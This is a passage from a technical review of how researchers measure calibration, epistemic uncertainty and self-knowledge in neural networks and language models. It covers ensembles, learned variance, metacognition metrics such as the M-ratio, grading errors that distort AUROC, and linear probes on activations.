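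Instruction-tuned models usually receive questions in a chat format, which could also affect their confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues separated the effect of the tuning from that of the format. On average, instruction tuning raised expected calibration error (ECE) by about 13 percentage points, and the chat format added less than 3.

Some calibration errors may be easy to correct. Lamb et al. (2025), in *Semantic-Level Confidence Calibration of Language Models via Temperature Scaling*, found that adjusting a model's temperature, a single number that controls how even its probabilities are, can improve semantic calibration. Adjusting it can't help if the model's responses contain no sign of doubt.

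### Does long reasoning really break calibration?

The strongest challenge to the findings on chain-of-thought comes from Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*. They collected 685,000 responses to science and maths questions, using models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The responses were long, averaging about 2,400 tokens on GPQA, a set of expert-level science questions. Agreement among ten responses was well calibrated across model families and datasets, even though all the models in this part of the study were instruction-tuned or trained to reason.

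Müller and colleagues present this as an extension of the earlier work, which they describe as limited to short answers. But Nakkiran and colleagues did test chain-of-thought and found poor calibration in many of the settings where Müller and colleagues found good calibration. Both studies used GSM8K. The theory is compatible with either result because it predicts calibration under a certain condition and does not rule it out elsewhere. The conflicting results do weaken the broader claim that chain-of-thought breaks calibration.

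Differences in method may account for some of the conflict. On multiple-choice questions, Müller and colleagues asked the models to judge each option separately as correct or incorrect. A yes-or-no verdict may be easier for a model to predict than the result of an open-ended calculation. The study also summarises its results with the correlation between confidence and accuracy, which can be perfect even when calibration is poor. If accuracy were always 20 points higher than confidence, the correlation would be 1, but the model would be badly underconfident. The study also reports calibration plots and expected calibration error (ECE), so the use of correlation cannot be the whole explanation.

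The number of samples could matter too. Wang and colleagues prove that the share of the largest group tends to overestimate semantic confidence, because chance helps decide which group is largest. If a model is evenly split between two answers, its true semantic confidence is 50%, but the larger group will contain on average about 62% of the responses with ten samples and about 56% with 50. The bias nearly disappears when one answer is much more likely than the others.

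This bias cannot have caused the underconfidence that Nakkiran and colleagues observed, since it works in the opposite direction. But with only ten samples, it could make an underconfident model look calibrated. It could also distort comparisons between model sizes, because a weaker model will often be closer to a tie between answers and so appear more confident than it is.

Wang and colleagues propose choosing the answer from one batch of responses and measuring its share in another. This removes the upward bias but introduces a downward one, because the answer chosen from the first batch is sometimes not the model's most likely one. They prove that the upward-biased and downward-biased estimates agree on easy questions and differ on hard ones, so the gap between them is a sign of difficulty. In tests of five commercial models on three sets of open-ended questions, the two-batch method usually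 gave a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence.

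## Uncertainty estimates when the network is too small or very large

Sampling many answers from one model can't reveal an error that the model makes every time. Another approach is to train several models on the same data and compare their answers. The models should agree where the data determine the answer, and they can differ elsewhere even if they fit the training examples equally well. The size of the difference serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. But networks that are too small can agree on the same wrong answer, and very large ones can agree even where data are scarce.

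### Turning disagreement into a number

A Bayesian starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible parameter values, and updates it with the training data to get a posterior. Predictions are then averages over all parameter values, weighted by their posterior probability, as Lorsung (2021) explains in *Understanding Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning*.

Researchers can't compute a large network's uncertainty exactly, so they approximate it. A Bayesian neural network learns a range of plausible values for each parameter and draws a new set for each prediction. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, often ten, trained separately from different random starting points. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through a single network many times, switching off a different random selection of units each time. Lorsung notes that many approximations can flag inputs far from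 the training data but are overconfident about inputs that fall in gaps within that data.

The usual way to measure the disagreement is with entropy, which is 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certain outcome. Let p₁, …, p_N be the probabilities from N models and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + mutual information

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual models estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the mutual information estimates epistemic uncertainty. The mutual information is how much, on average, learning which model made the prediction reduces uncertainty about the predicted label, so it is zero if all the models give the same probabilities.

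For example, suppose two models each give a probability that a photo shows a cat and not a dog.

| Model 1 | Model 2 | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90% | 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 90% | 90% | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits | 0 |

The average probability is 50% in each of the first two cases, and only the decomposition tells them apart. In the last case, the epistemic estimate is zero even if the photo shows a dog and both models are wrong.

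### When every model is too small

In an ensemble of a thousand trigram models, every model would assign 50% each to "her mind" and "his mind", because the earlier pronoun is outside its context. The decomposition would give 1 bit of aleatoric uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty, although a model that could use the pronoun would have no uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman count capacity error as epistemic, but this method classifies it as aleatoric.

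Abbas, Sokota and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Dyna-Style Planning Under Limited Model Capacity*, studied the problem using a simple curve. They trained networks on 5,000 points from y = x + sin(4x) + sin(13x), with x between −1 and 2. The large network had three hidden layers of 64 units, the medium one a single layer of 2,048, and the small one a single layer of 64. The researchers estimated uncertainty with dropout, ensembles and randomised priors, a variant of ensembles that adds a different fixed random function to each member.

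They compared these methods with learned variance, in which a network outputs both a prediction μ and an estimate σ² of its squared error at each input. The network learns both by minimising

(y − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

If the squared error in some region is 0.25, the loss there is lowest, at −0.19, when σ² is also 0.25. It rises to 10.2 if σ² is 0.01 and to 0.72 if σ² is 4. The network therefore reduces its loss by giving a high variance wherever it can't predict well, whether because the data are noisy or because the curve is too complicated for it to fit.

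The large network fitted the curve, and its ensemble members disagreed strongly outside the training range, as they should. The other two networks missed parts of the curve. Within the training range, learned variance reliably reflected their errors, but dropout, ensembles and randomised priors did not. The 5,000 points leave little doubt about which parameters fit best, so ensemble members learn similar curves that are wrong in the same places. More data would make these curves more similar without removing the error.

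Parameter count does not predict these results well. The medium network has about 6,100 parameters, compared with 8,500 for the large one and 190 for the small one. A layer of 2,048 units is also wide enough to represent a curve with about six waves, so it probably failed because of how it was trained, not because of a strict limit on what the network could represent.

### A small network that can estimate its own errors

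Abbas and colleagues also tested whether these estimates are useful for planning. In Acrobot, a simulation loosely based on a gymnast swinging on a high bar, an agent used a small network to predict its movements several steps ahead. Planning with this network could speed up learning when it had 64 or 128 hidden units, but could badly damage learning when it had 4 or 16.

The researchers then gave less weight to longer sequences of predictions when the learned variance along them was high. Even with 4 or 16 hidden units, the agent's final performance now matched that of an agent that did not plan, and it learned from less experience. Training with the new loss but using every prediction as before did not bring this improvement, so the benefit came from giving less weight to uncertain predictions.

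Ensemble disagreement was a poor substitute for learned variance. With four hidden units, it worked about as well early in training, but performance consistently collapsed later, presumably because the ensemble's members converged on similar wrong parameters. In an ensemble of 20 such networks, disagreement became less correlated with the actual squared error during training, while learned variance became more correlated with it. Combining the two gave the highest correlation throughout training.

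The network with four hidden units was too small to predict Acrobot's movements accurately, but the same units also estimated its prediction error well enough for planning. This is evidence that a small network can still have the capacity to represent its ignorance. However, Acrobot is a simple system, and its difficult situations may be easy to recognise, so the experiment does not show that a small language model could do the same for obscure facts.

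Butter, Diefenbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Know What You Don't Flow*, found a similar difference between the methods in networks that learn probability densities for particle physics. On a simple test density, they increased the training set from 125 to 512,000 points. Learned variance stayed constant, while the uncertainty from a Bayesian network fell in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of training points. When they added noise to the target, learned variance rose with the noise but the Bayesian uncertainty did not. These experiments varied noise and the amount of data but not network size, so they do not test capacity error directly.

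Learned variance can't distinguish capacity error from noise, because both make the outcome hard for the network to predict. Comparing the network with a larger one can help, and some researchers do this by using a larger language model as a stand-in for the truth. Learned variance also has no training signal for inputs unlike the training data, where ensembles are most useful.

### The collapse of epistemic uncertainty

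*The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reports that larger networks often don't have more epistemic uncertainty when data are scarce. In theory they should, because a larger network can fit the same examples in more ways. Fellaji and Pennerath trained networks of many sizes on different amounts of data from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes), and estimated uncertainty with ensembles of ten networks and with dropout.

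On MNIST, epistemic uncertainty fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, it was low for large networks with little training data, where the researchers had expected a peak. Accuracy did not fall in the larger networks, so overfitting does not explain the result.

The researchers also measured how well epistemic uncertainty separated CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images of house numbers. It separated the two well for large networks with plenty of data. For large networks with little data, the AUROC fell below 0.5, meaning the unfamiliar images tended to get lower uncertainty than the familiar ones. Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain why the same happened for small networks with plenty of data.

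In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) proposes that a wide network behaves like an ensemble whose members have already been averaged. Suppose half of all plausible models give an event a probability of 90% and the other half give it 10%. A large ensemble of these models has 0.53 bits of epistemic uncertainty. If one instead averages the models in groups of 100, each group's probability is typically within about 4 percentage points of 50%, and the epistemic uncertainty measured across groups is only about 0.005 bits. Total uncertainty is still about 1 bit, but nearly all of it now counts as aleatoric.

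For explicit groups of models, this collapse follows from the mathematics. Kirsch confirmed it by dividing 24 CIFAR-10 classifiers into groups of 1 to 12. As the groups grew, epistemic uncertainty on images of house numbers collapsed and became modestly less effective for detecting those images.

That a single wide network averages away disagreement among its subnetworks is only a hypothesis. To test it, Kirsch searched one wide MNIST network for ten subnetworks that had low loss on the training images and differed from one another as much as possible. They disagreed nearly as much as ten separately trained networks of the same width. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't prove it, because the search favoured subnetworks that disagreed. The subnetworks' combined entropy was also worse at detecting unfamiliar images than the full network's ordinary entropy.

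### Why confident ensembles have little room to disagree

Part of the collapse may come from the entropy formula. In *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers with 4, 8, 18 and 41 million parameters, treating seven classes from each dataset as familiar and three as unfamiliar. As the networks grew, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty shrank, while accuracy and the detection of unfamiliar images improved. The epistemic share of total uncertainty fell to about 20% in the largest networks.

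The paper shows that an ensemble with few members can't have a high epistemic share when its average prediction is very confident. Suppose there are two classes and the average prediction gives 95% to one of them, for a total uncertainty of 0.286 bits. With two members, disagreement is greatest when one gives that class 100% and the other gives it 90%, and the epistemic share is still only 18%. With ten members, nine can give 100% and one 50%, for a share of 65%. With twenty, one can give 0% and the rest 100%, which makes all the uncertainty epistemic.

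The limit becomes tighter as confidence rises. If the average prediction is 99.5%, a two-member ensemble can have an epistemic share of at most 11%. Larger networks tend to be more confident, so their epistemic share can fall for this reason alone. Christensen and colleagues prove the exact limit for two classes and conjecture it for more than two. They do not claim it is the only cause of the collapse.

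Adding members increased the epistemic share in the experiments and improved detection. But small ensembles underestimate disagreement. If half of all plausible models give 90% and half give 10%, two randomly chosen models will agree half the time. Average epistemic uncertainty is therefore 0.27 bits with two members, compared with about 0.48 with ten and 0.53 with a very large ensemble. After a correction for this bias, average epistemic uncertainty was mostly flat once there were at least as many members as classes. Much of the apparent recovery in absolute epistemic uncertainty therefore came from measuring the same disagreement more accurately.

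A smaller epistemic estimate can still help detect unfamiliar images. Halving the estimate for every image would preserve their ranking and leave the AUROC unchanged, although a threshold chosen for a small network might then miss unfamiliar images in a large one. On MNIST, Kirsch found that detection improved slightly with width even as epistemic uncertainty collapsed. The failures that Fellaji and Pennerath found on CIFAR-10 are more serious because the ranking was reversed, which changing the threshold cannot fix.

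The label "epistemic" is also less reliable than the formula suggests. In the experiments by Christensen and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty often detected unfamiliar images better than epistemic uncertainty did.

Under some methods, epistemic uncertainty does not shrink as networks get larger. Butter and colleagues compared Bayesian networks with 1.3 million and 6.4 million parameters on simulated collisions that produce pairs of top quarks. With little training data, the larger network had more uncertainty, as theory predicts. At around 100,000 events, uncertainty fell at the same rate in both networks.

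However, the researchers attribute the difference on small datasets to known stability problems in Bayesian networks that have far more parameters than the data can constrain. The ranges of the unconstrained parameters drift back towards the prior, which can add uncertainty, so the larger network's greater uncertainty may be an artefact of the method rather than a better estimate of what it had failed to learn.

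### Are larger image classifiers overconfident?

In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues gave the best-known evidence that larger networks are overconfident. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 4.85% for a 5-layer LeNet, an older design, and 16.53% for a 110-layer ResNet. Among ResNets, the error grew substantially as they added layers or widened them.

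Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can reduce the training loss further by becoming more confident. Larger networks can fit the training images more closely, so they become more confident on average, including on new images they get wrong. During one training run, the ResNet's error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on those images rose. The theory that minimising loss leads to calibration does not cover this case, because it applies only when the loss on training data matches the loss on new data.

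Guo and colleagues found that calibration worsened with network size, and also with weaker regularisation (less pressure to keep parameters small) and batch normalisation (a technique that makes deep networks easier to train).

Temperature scaling corrected most of the overconfidence by adjusting a single number. It reduced the calibration error to 2.02% for LeNet and 1.26% for the ResNet, so the larger network became the better calibrated one. The ResNet's original error was therefore mostly a general excess of confidence, not an inability to represent the right level.

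Later architectures weakened the link between size and overconfidence. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) compared 180 image classifiers from 16 families. Several recent families were both more accurate and better calibrated than older models. Within most families, larger models still had slightly higher calibration error on ordinary test images, even after temperature scaling. But on blurred, pixelated or otherwise corrupted images, larger models were better calibrated in most families.

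Model size could not explain the differences in calibration between model families. At the same accuracy, vision transformers were better calibrated than a family based on ResNets, and changing the size of the ResNets did not remove the difference. More pretraining data did not consistently improve calibration either. One ResNet had an expected calibration error of 0.0185 whether it was pretrained on 1.3 million images or 300 million.

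Accuracy may matter more than these differences in calibration to a user who can decline to act on doubtful predictions. Minderer and colleagues compared a large ResNet with a smaller one whose error rate was 8 percentage points higher but whose expected calibration error was 0.009 lower. The large model had the lower total penalty for mistakes and abstentions as long as users declined no more than about 70% of its predictions.

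Small differences in ECE can also depend on how researchers calculate it. When each confidence group contains few answers, chance makes the gap between confidence and accuracy look larger, though usually less so for more accurate models. Among the ResNets that Minderer and colleagues tested, whether more accurate models appeared better or worse calibrated depended on the number of groups.

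## Measuring self-knowledge separately from accuracy

Suppose three models state 90% confidence in every answer, and they are right 40%, 60% and 88% of the time.

| Accuracy | Expected calibration error (ECE) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 88% | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.5 |

The Brier score is the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. Both the Brier score and ECE improve sharply from the weakest of the three models to the strongest, although no model's confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. If the stronger models were also larger, the improvement in either score would look like evidence that self-knowledge increases with size.

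### Calibration scores that follow general ability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated how often a better score on a safety benchmark merely reflects a more capable model. For most benchmarks, they measured capability by combining the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, weighted so that the combined score varied as much as possible across models. They then correlated this measure with the safety score. For calibration, they used accuracy on the same test as the measure of capability instead.

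The correlation with accuracy depended on the measure. On MMLU, it was 95.5% for the Brier score but only 20.1% for root-mean-square calibration error, which resembles ECE but squares the gaps before averaging them. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%.

Splitting the Brier score into two parts explains the difference. If a(c) is the accuracy of the answers with confidence c, then

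Brier score = average of (a(c) − c)² + average of a(c)·(1 − a(c))

The left-hand part is calibration error, and the right-hand part is called refinement. Refinement is 0.24 for the model that is right 60% of the time and 0.106 for the one that is right 88% of the time. For the second model, refinement is nearly all of the score. A model can reduce refinement by being right more often or by sorting its answers into groups that are almost all right or almost all wrong, which requires discrimination. The total score doesn't show which of these the model did.

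Ren and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models by root-mean-square calibration error, which is only weakly linked to accuracy. But it doesn't measure self-knowledge, since a model with the same confidence in every answer can be perfectly calibrated. The weak link with accuracy may also depend on the kind of confidence used. Ren and colleagues used the probabilities that models gave to the possible answers, which a weak model can spread more evenly. In Shen's tests, which used the confidence that models stated, calibration error fell as accuracy rose.

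### Discrimination and the difficulty of the task

AUROC doesn't reward constant confidence, and neither does measuring how much a model's error rate falls when it declines the questions it is least sure about. Researchers call the share of questions a model answers its coverage, and its error rate on those questions its risk. If confidence is constant, declining questions doesn't lower risk, so the three models have risks of 60%, 40% and 12% at any coverage. Risk at a given coverage helps someone choose a model, but it largely reflects accuracy.

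AUROC depends on accuracy in a less obvious way, which signal detection theory, a framework from the psychology of perception, can explain. Suppose a model has to decide whether a sentence comes from speech or writing. The theory assumes that the model reduces each sentence to a single number, its evidence, and answers "written" if that number is high enough. The evidence for spoken and written sentences follows two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their centres in standard deviations:

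d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is the share of written sentences that the model labels "written", and the false-alarm rate is the share of spoken sentences that it labels "written". The function z converts a share into standard deviations, so z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A model with a hit rate of 84% and a false-alarm rate of 16% has a d′ of about 2, the difference between those two z values.

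Evidence far from the dividing line justifies more confidence than evidence close to it. Meta-d′ is the d′ that an ideal model, one that bases its confidence on all its evidence, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. The M-ratio, which is meta-d′ divided by d′, measures metacognitive efficiency. The values below are for two ideal models on a task where both answers are equally common.

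| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| d′ | 1 | 2 |
| Accuracy | 69% | 84% |
| Risk at 50% coverage | 21% | 4% |
| AUROC | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| meta-d′ | 1 | 2 |
| M-ratio | 1 | 1 |

Both models make the best possible use of their evidence, but the stronger one has a much higher AUROC because its evidence is better. If its AUROC were only 0.66, the same as the weaker model's, its M-ratio would be 0.5. An M-ratio above 1 is possible if a model's confidence draws on information that its answer did not use.

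In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral-Medium-2508 three tasks, each with two possible answers: judging whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model did each task 10,000 or 20,000 times and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. M-ratios ranged from about 0.65 to 0.90, below the ideal value of 1.

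AUROC largely followed d′, with a rank correlation of 0.9. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, AUROC differed significantly between tasks but the M-ratio did not. In one comparison, Mistral on speech and writing had a higher M-ratio but a lower AUROC than DeepSeek on positive and negative sentences. When different models did the same task, the two measures mostly agreed, because the models usually had similar values of d′. Small and large models often differ much more in d′, so AUROC is riskier for studying size than for comparing models of similar ability.

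The M-ratio is an imperfect correction. Servajean and Servajean note that recent work has challenged the assumption that it doesn't depend on task performance or on a general tendency towards high or low confidence. The M-ratio also assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve, which may not be true.

### Why the M-ratio fails for open-ended questions

A model can answer "Who painted *Guernica*?" with any of thousands of names, rather than choosing between two alternatives like "spoken" and "written", so the task has no hit rate or false-alarm rate from which to calculate d′.

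Researchers can force the question into this form by treating "right" and "wrong" as the two alternatives and confidence as the evidence. But then d′ and meta-d′ both measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Cacioli (2026) points out in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* that this makes the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ close to 1 by construction. The remaining differences between models mostly reflect whether confidence varies more among right answers or among wrong ones.

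*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) has a similar problem. It calculates both d′ and meta-d′ from the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold, so their ratio doesn't correct for how well a model does the task. Its experiments do show how much the confidence scale matters. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common confidence values accounted for 78% to 92% of its answers. Changing the scale to 0–20 raised the ratio for Llama-4-Maverick from 0.82 to 0.89, a bigger difference than the 0.06 between Maverick and the smaller Llama-4-Scout on the original scale.

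For open-ended questions, Cacioli instead uses normalised metacognitive information:

I(correct; confidence) / H(correct)

H(correct) is the entropy of whether an answer is right, and I(correct; confidence) is how much knowing the model's confidence reduces that uncertainty on average. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, so H(correct) is 0.97 bits. It gives high confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and low confidence to the other 50, of which 20 are right. Knowing the confidence reduces the average uncertainty to 0.85 bits, a reduction of 0.12 bits, or 13% of the original uncertainty. The reduction would be 0% if the model gave every answer the same confidence, and 100% if its confidence perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones.

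This measure doesn't assume bell curves or require a choice between two answers. Dividing by H(correct) adjusts for how much uncertainty there was to remove, but not for the quality of the model's evidence. For the ideal models with d′ of 1 and 2, the measure is about 6% and 19%, although both have an M-ratio of 1, so the name "metacognitive efficiency" is somewhat misleading. Comparing small and large models on open-ended questions still requires some other way to hold accuracy constant.

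### A perfect correlation that disappeared

Cacioli tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B. At each of seven temperatures, every model answered 5,000 questions from TriviaQA and 3,000 from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, for a total of 224,000 trials. Cacioli measured confidence as the average log-probability of the tokens in the answer.

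Earlier versions of the paper reported that more accurate models had less informative confidence, with a rank correlation of −1.00. Cacioli withdrew this finding in July 2026 after discovering a fault in the program that marked the answers. The table gives the TriviaQA results at temperature 1.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Information, original | Information, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
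| Mistral-7B | 42.7% | 56.0% | 0.328 | 0.206 |
| Llama-3-8B, base | 42.8% | 47.8% | 0.292 | 0.300 |
| Llama-3-8B, instruction-tuned | 54.3% | 58.4% | 0.276 | 0.263 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.0% | 62.7% | 0.143 | 0.151 |

The program accepted an answer if it exactly matched a known correct answer or was spelled very similarly, so it often rejected correct answers given inside longer sentences. People who checked 1,200 answers found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. Cacioli changed the program to accept any response that contained a known correct answer, which raised its agreement with the human graders from 0.76 to 0.86.

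After the correction, Mistral's confidence ranked third in informativeness instead of first. The correlation between accuracy and informativeness became −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on Natural Questions.

The original correlation was weak evidence even without the marking fault. Mistral and the base Llama differed in accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, or about five questions out of 5,000. If they had swapped places, the correlation would have been −0.80. The 224,000 trials made the estimate for each model precise, but the correlation still compared only four models. With four models, random orderings produce a correlation of −1.00 one time in 24, and one of −0.80 or lower one time in six.

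### How a marking error can look like self-knowledge

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) had already described the general problem in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They prove that AUROC is biased if marking errors correlate with the confidence measure.

For example, suppose a model gives 50 short answers and 50 long ones, and half of each are right. It has high confidence in every short answer and low confidence in every long one, so its true AUROC is 0.5. If the marking program rejects all the long answers, 25 short answers count as right and the other 75 answers as wrong. The measured AUROC rises to 0.83, even though the model's confidence is unrelated to whether its answers are actually right. Something similar probably happened with Mistral, whose AUROC fell from 0.855 to 0.792 when Cacioli corrected the marking.

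Santilli and colleagues tested eight confidence measures with seven methods of marking answers, and found that the marking method changed which confidence measures looked best. Answer length alone worked fairly well as a confidence measure when the marking relied on overlap in wording, but came last when a language model judged the answers. The language model's verdicts also agreed best with human labels for 450 answers. The researchers recommend using a language model as the judge, but warn against using the same model to produce the confidence scores, because the errors could be correlated.

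Marking errors unrelated to confidence do less harm, since they only pull AUROC towards 0.5. But they can distort a comparison between small and large models if the marking program makes more errors on one model's answers. Cacioli's corrected program still has this problem. In a further check, 18.4% of the answers it rejected were right, and this error rate varied between models by a factor of 2.4.

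### What survived the correction

The four models still differ nearly twofold in how informative their confidence is on TriviaQA. Cacioli also reports that Gemma's confidence is the least informative on both sets of questions, but Mistral has the lowest value in the paper's figures for Natural Questions (0.085, compared with 0.108 for Gemma).

Confidence was least informative on science and technology for all four models. Raising the temperature made the models less accurate, but for three of them it barely changed how informative their confidence was. This is evidence that accuracy and discrimination can vary separately in a model with a fixed number of parameters.

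Models with more informative confidence also gained more accuracy from declining the half of the questions on which their confidence was lowest. The base Llama's accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0%, the instruction-tuned Llama's from 58.4% to 82.8%, and Gemma's from 62.7% to 80.1%. The rank correlation between informativeness and accuracy gain was +1.00, again with four models.

Cacioli argues that accuracy doesn't confound the gain much because the gain is measured within each model. But a more accurate model has less room to improve. Gemma could have gained at most 37 points and the base Llama 48. As a share of the maximum, the gains were 55% for the base Llama, 59% for the instruction-tuned Llama and 47% for Gemma, which puts the instruction-tuned Llama ahead of the base Llama instead of behind it.

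Before the correction, Cacioli's *Before You Interpret the Profile* (2026) cited the "fully inverted rankings". The survey by Liu and colleagues also repeated the claim that AUROC and the M-ratio rank the models in opposite orders, and treated it as evidence that the M-ratio captures something AUROC misses. Cacioli has since replaced the M-ratio for these questions with a measure that ranks the four models exactly as AUROC does.

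### Self-knowledge or a sense of difficulty

A model could discriminate well between its correct and incorrect answers just by recognising questions that are hard for most models. This would raise its AUROC, M-ratio and normalised metacognitive information even if it had no information about its own particular strengths and weaknesses.

Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tried to separate self-knowledge from accuracy. They asked 20 models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the yes-or-no replies with the models' results. For each pair of models, they looked at the questions where one said yes and the other said no, and checked whether the one that said yes did better. If both models rely on the same sense of difficulty and differ only in how readily they say yes, their disagreements should be little help in predicting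 which will be right.

Kendall's τ, a correlation that is 0 if the disagreements are uninformative and 1 if they are perfectly informative, averaged only 0.037 on general-knowledge questions from SQuAD. Even this small effect disappeared among models with similar accuracy. Differences in accuracy can create a correlation even if the models can't tell which questions they will get right. For instance, a model that declines every question and gets none right will always be less confident and less successful than a good model.

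The exception was a set of maths problems, where the effect persisted at matched accuracy. It came from pairs in which only one model had training in step-by-step reasoning. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the models with this training often solved it first and then reported whether they had succeeded. That is a sensible way to answer, but it tests whether a model can do the task rather than whether it can predict success beforehand.

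The average confidence of all the models also predicted an individual model's results about as well as, or better than, that model's own confidence. For Claude 3 Haiku on SQuAD, the AUROC was 0.75 using the average and 0.62 using Haiku's own confidence. A model can still use a shared sense of difficulty to decline obscure questions. But if larger models have a higher AUROC, it may be because they are better at recognising hard questions in general. Researchers can test this by checking whether a model's confidence predicts its own errors better than it predicts the errors of another model with the same accuracy.

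Moran and Whiting asked for only one yes-or-no reply per question, which could hide small differences in confidence. They also didn't test very small models, so the results don't show how the ability changes with size.

Comparing a handful of models is unlikely to settle that question. *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) gave eight models five tests of confidence and found no statistically significant correlation between the combined score and outside measures. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level, so the study could easily miss a moderately strong relationship.

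### Designs that could isolate capacity

The most direct approach is to compare models of different sizes that have the same accuracy. One way is to give the larger model harder questions until both models get 50% right. The mix of difficulty for each model also has to match, because it affects how well a model can predict which questions it will get right. If half the questions are trivial for a model and half are impossible, the prediction is easy. If the model has a 50% chance on every question, even perfect knowledge of those chances gives an AUROC of 0.5.

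Researchers could instead keep the questions the same and compare the fully trained small model with an earlier, equally accurate checkpoint of the larger one, though the two would have seen different amounts of text. If the larger model were still better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones across several model families, that would be good evidence that size helps beyond its effect on accuracy.

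Another design keeps size fixed and varies the training. If a small model learns to recognise its errors without becoming more accurate, it already had enough capacity to do so. If it doesn't learn to, the training method may be at fault, so failure doesn't prove that the model lacks capacity. Better calibration alone doesn't show that a model has learned to recognise its errors. As *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) notes, temperature scaling can reduce calibration error without altering a model's parameters, and models can also appear to improve by exploiting patterns in the prompts or benchmark.

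The test questions should therefore cover subjects that were not in the training data. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition*, trained ten models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering. On questions similar to the training ones, the predictions tracked the models' actual accuracy. On other subjects, they tracked how consistently a model answered, which doesn't reveal errors the model makes every time.

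Compressing a trained model, by storing each parameter with fewer bits or removing some parameters, reduces its capacity without changing its training data. Compression usually lowers accuracy too, so the most informative questions are those the original model got right and the compressed one gets wrong. If confidence falls on those questions, the compressed model still represents some of its ignorance, but if confidence stays high, compression has damaged its self-knowledge as well as its factual knowledge. A model compressed after training may still behave differently from one that was small from the start.

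Training small networks from scratch on invented facts gives the most control, because researchers know exactly which facts each network was trained on and how often. They could use biographies of imaginary people, as Allen-Zhu and Li did, then ask about those people and about others who weren't in the training data. Each question about a birthday has one right answer in a fixed format, which avoids the marking problems that affected Cacioli's study.

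Such an experiment could vary the number of parameters and the number of people independently. On Guo and Li's theory, networks with the same number of bits of memory per fact should mistake strangers for known people equally often. If a larger network made fewer of these mistakes with the same memory per fact and the same accuracy on known people, size would be helping in some way that memory doesn't explain. Adding parameters while keeping the number of people fixed would test the effect of memory. Researchers could also add layers and make each one narrower, keeping the number of parameters fixed, to test whether more steps of computation help.

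## Internal signals of doubt in small and large language models

A small model's activations may contain information about its errors even when its stated confidence is uninformative. Researchers usually look for this information with a probe.

### How a probe works

To train a probe, researchers ask a model a large number of questions, mark each answer right or wrong, and save the activations at one layer just before the answer begins. These activations form a vector h, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. The probe computes

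score = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one per activation, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b until right answers tend to get high scores and wrong answers low ones. The model's own parameters stay fixed. The researchers then test the probe on new questions, because a probe with 4,000 weights can separate almost any 400 training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random.

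If a probe can predict a model's success on new questions, the activations contain information correlated with success, but the model may not use it. For example, activations usually carry some information about a question's length. If a model tends to fail on long questions, a probe can predict its failures from length, even if length doesn't affect any internal signal of doubt.

In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe predicted whether a program would pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, before the model had written any of it. Prompt length alone gave an AUROC of 0.657, so the researchers also controlled for length by subtracting from every activation the part that a linear function of prompt length could predict.

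Question difficulty is harder to rule out as an explanation for a probe's success. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studies models that run the same layers several times. A probe on the activations predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.683, while the model's log-probabilities combined with simple features of the question reached 0.681. Adding the activations to those features improved the prediction by only about 0.05.

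The paper then compares right and wrong answers to the same question, which holds difficulty constant. Partway through each answer, the probe scored the right one higher in 74% of 73 pairs, compared with 52% for the simple features. The probe had found a real signal, but a program that only counted words in the 48 tokens the model had just written reached 75%, so the signal was also visible in the text.

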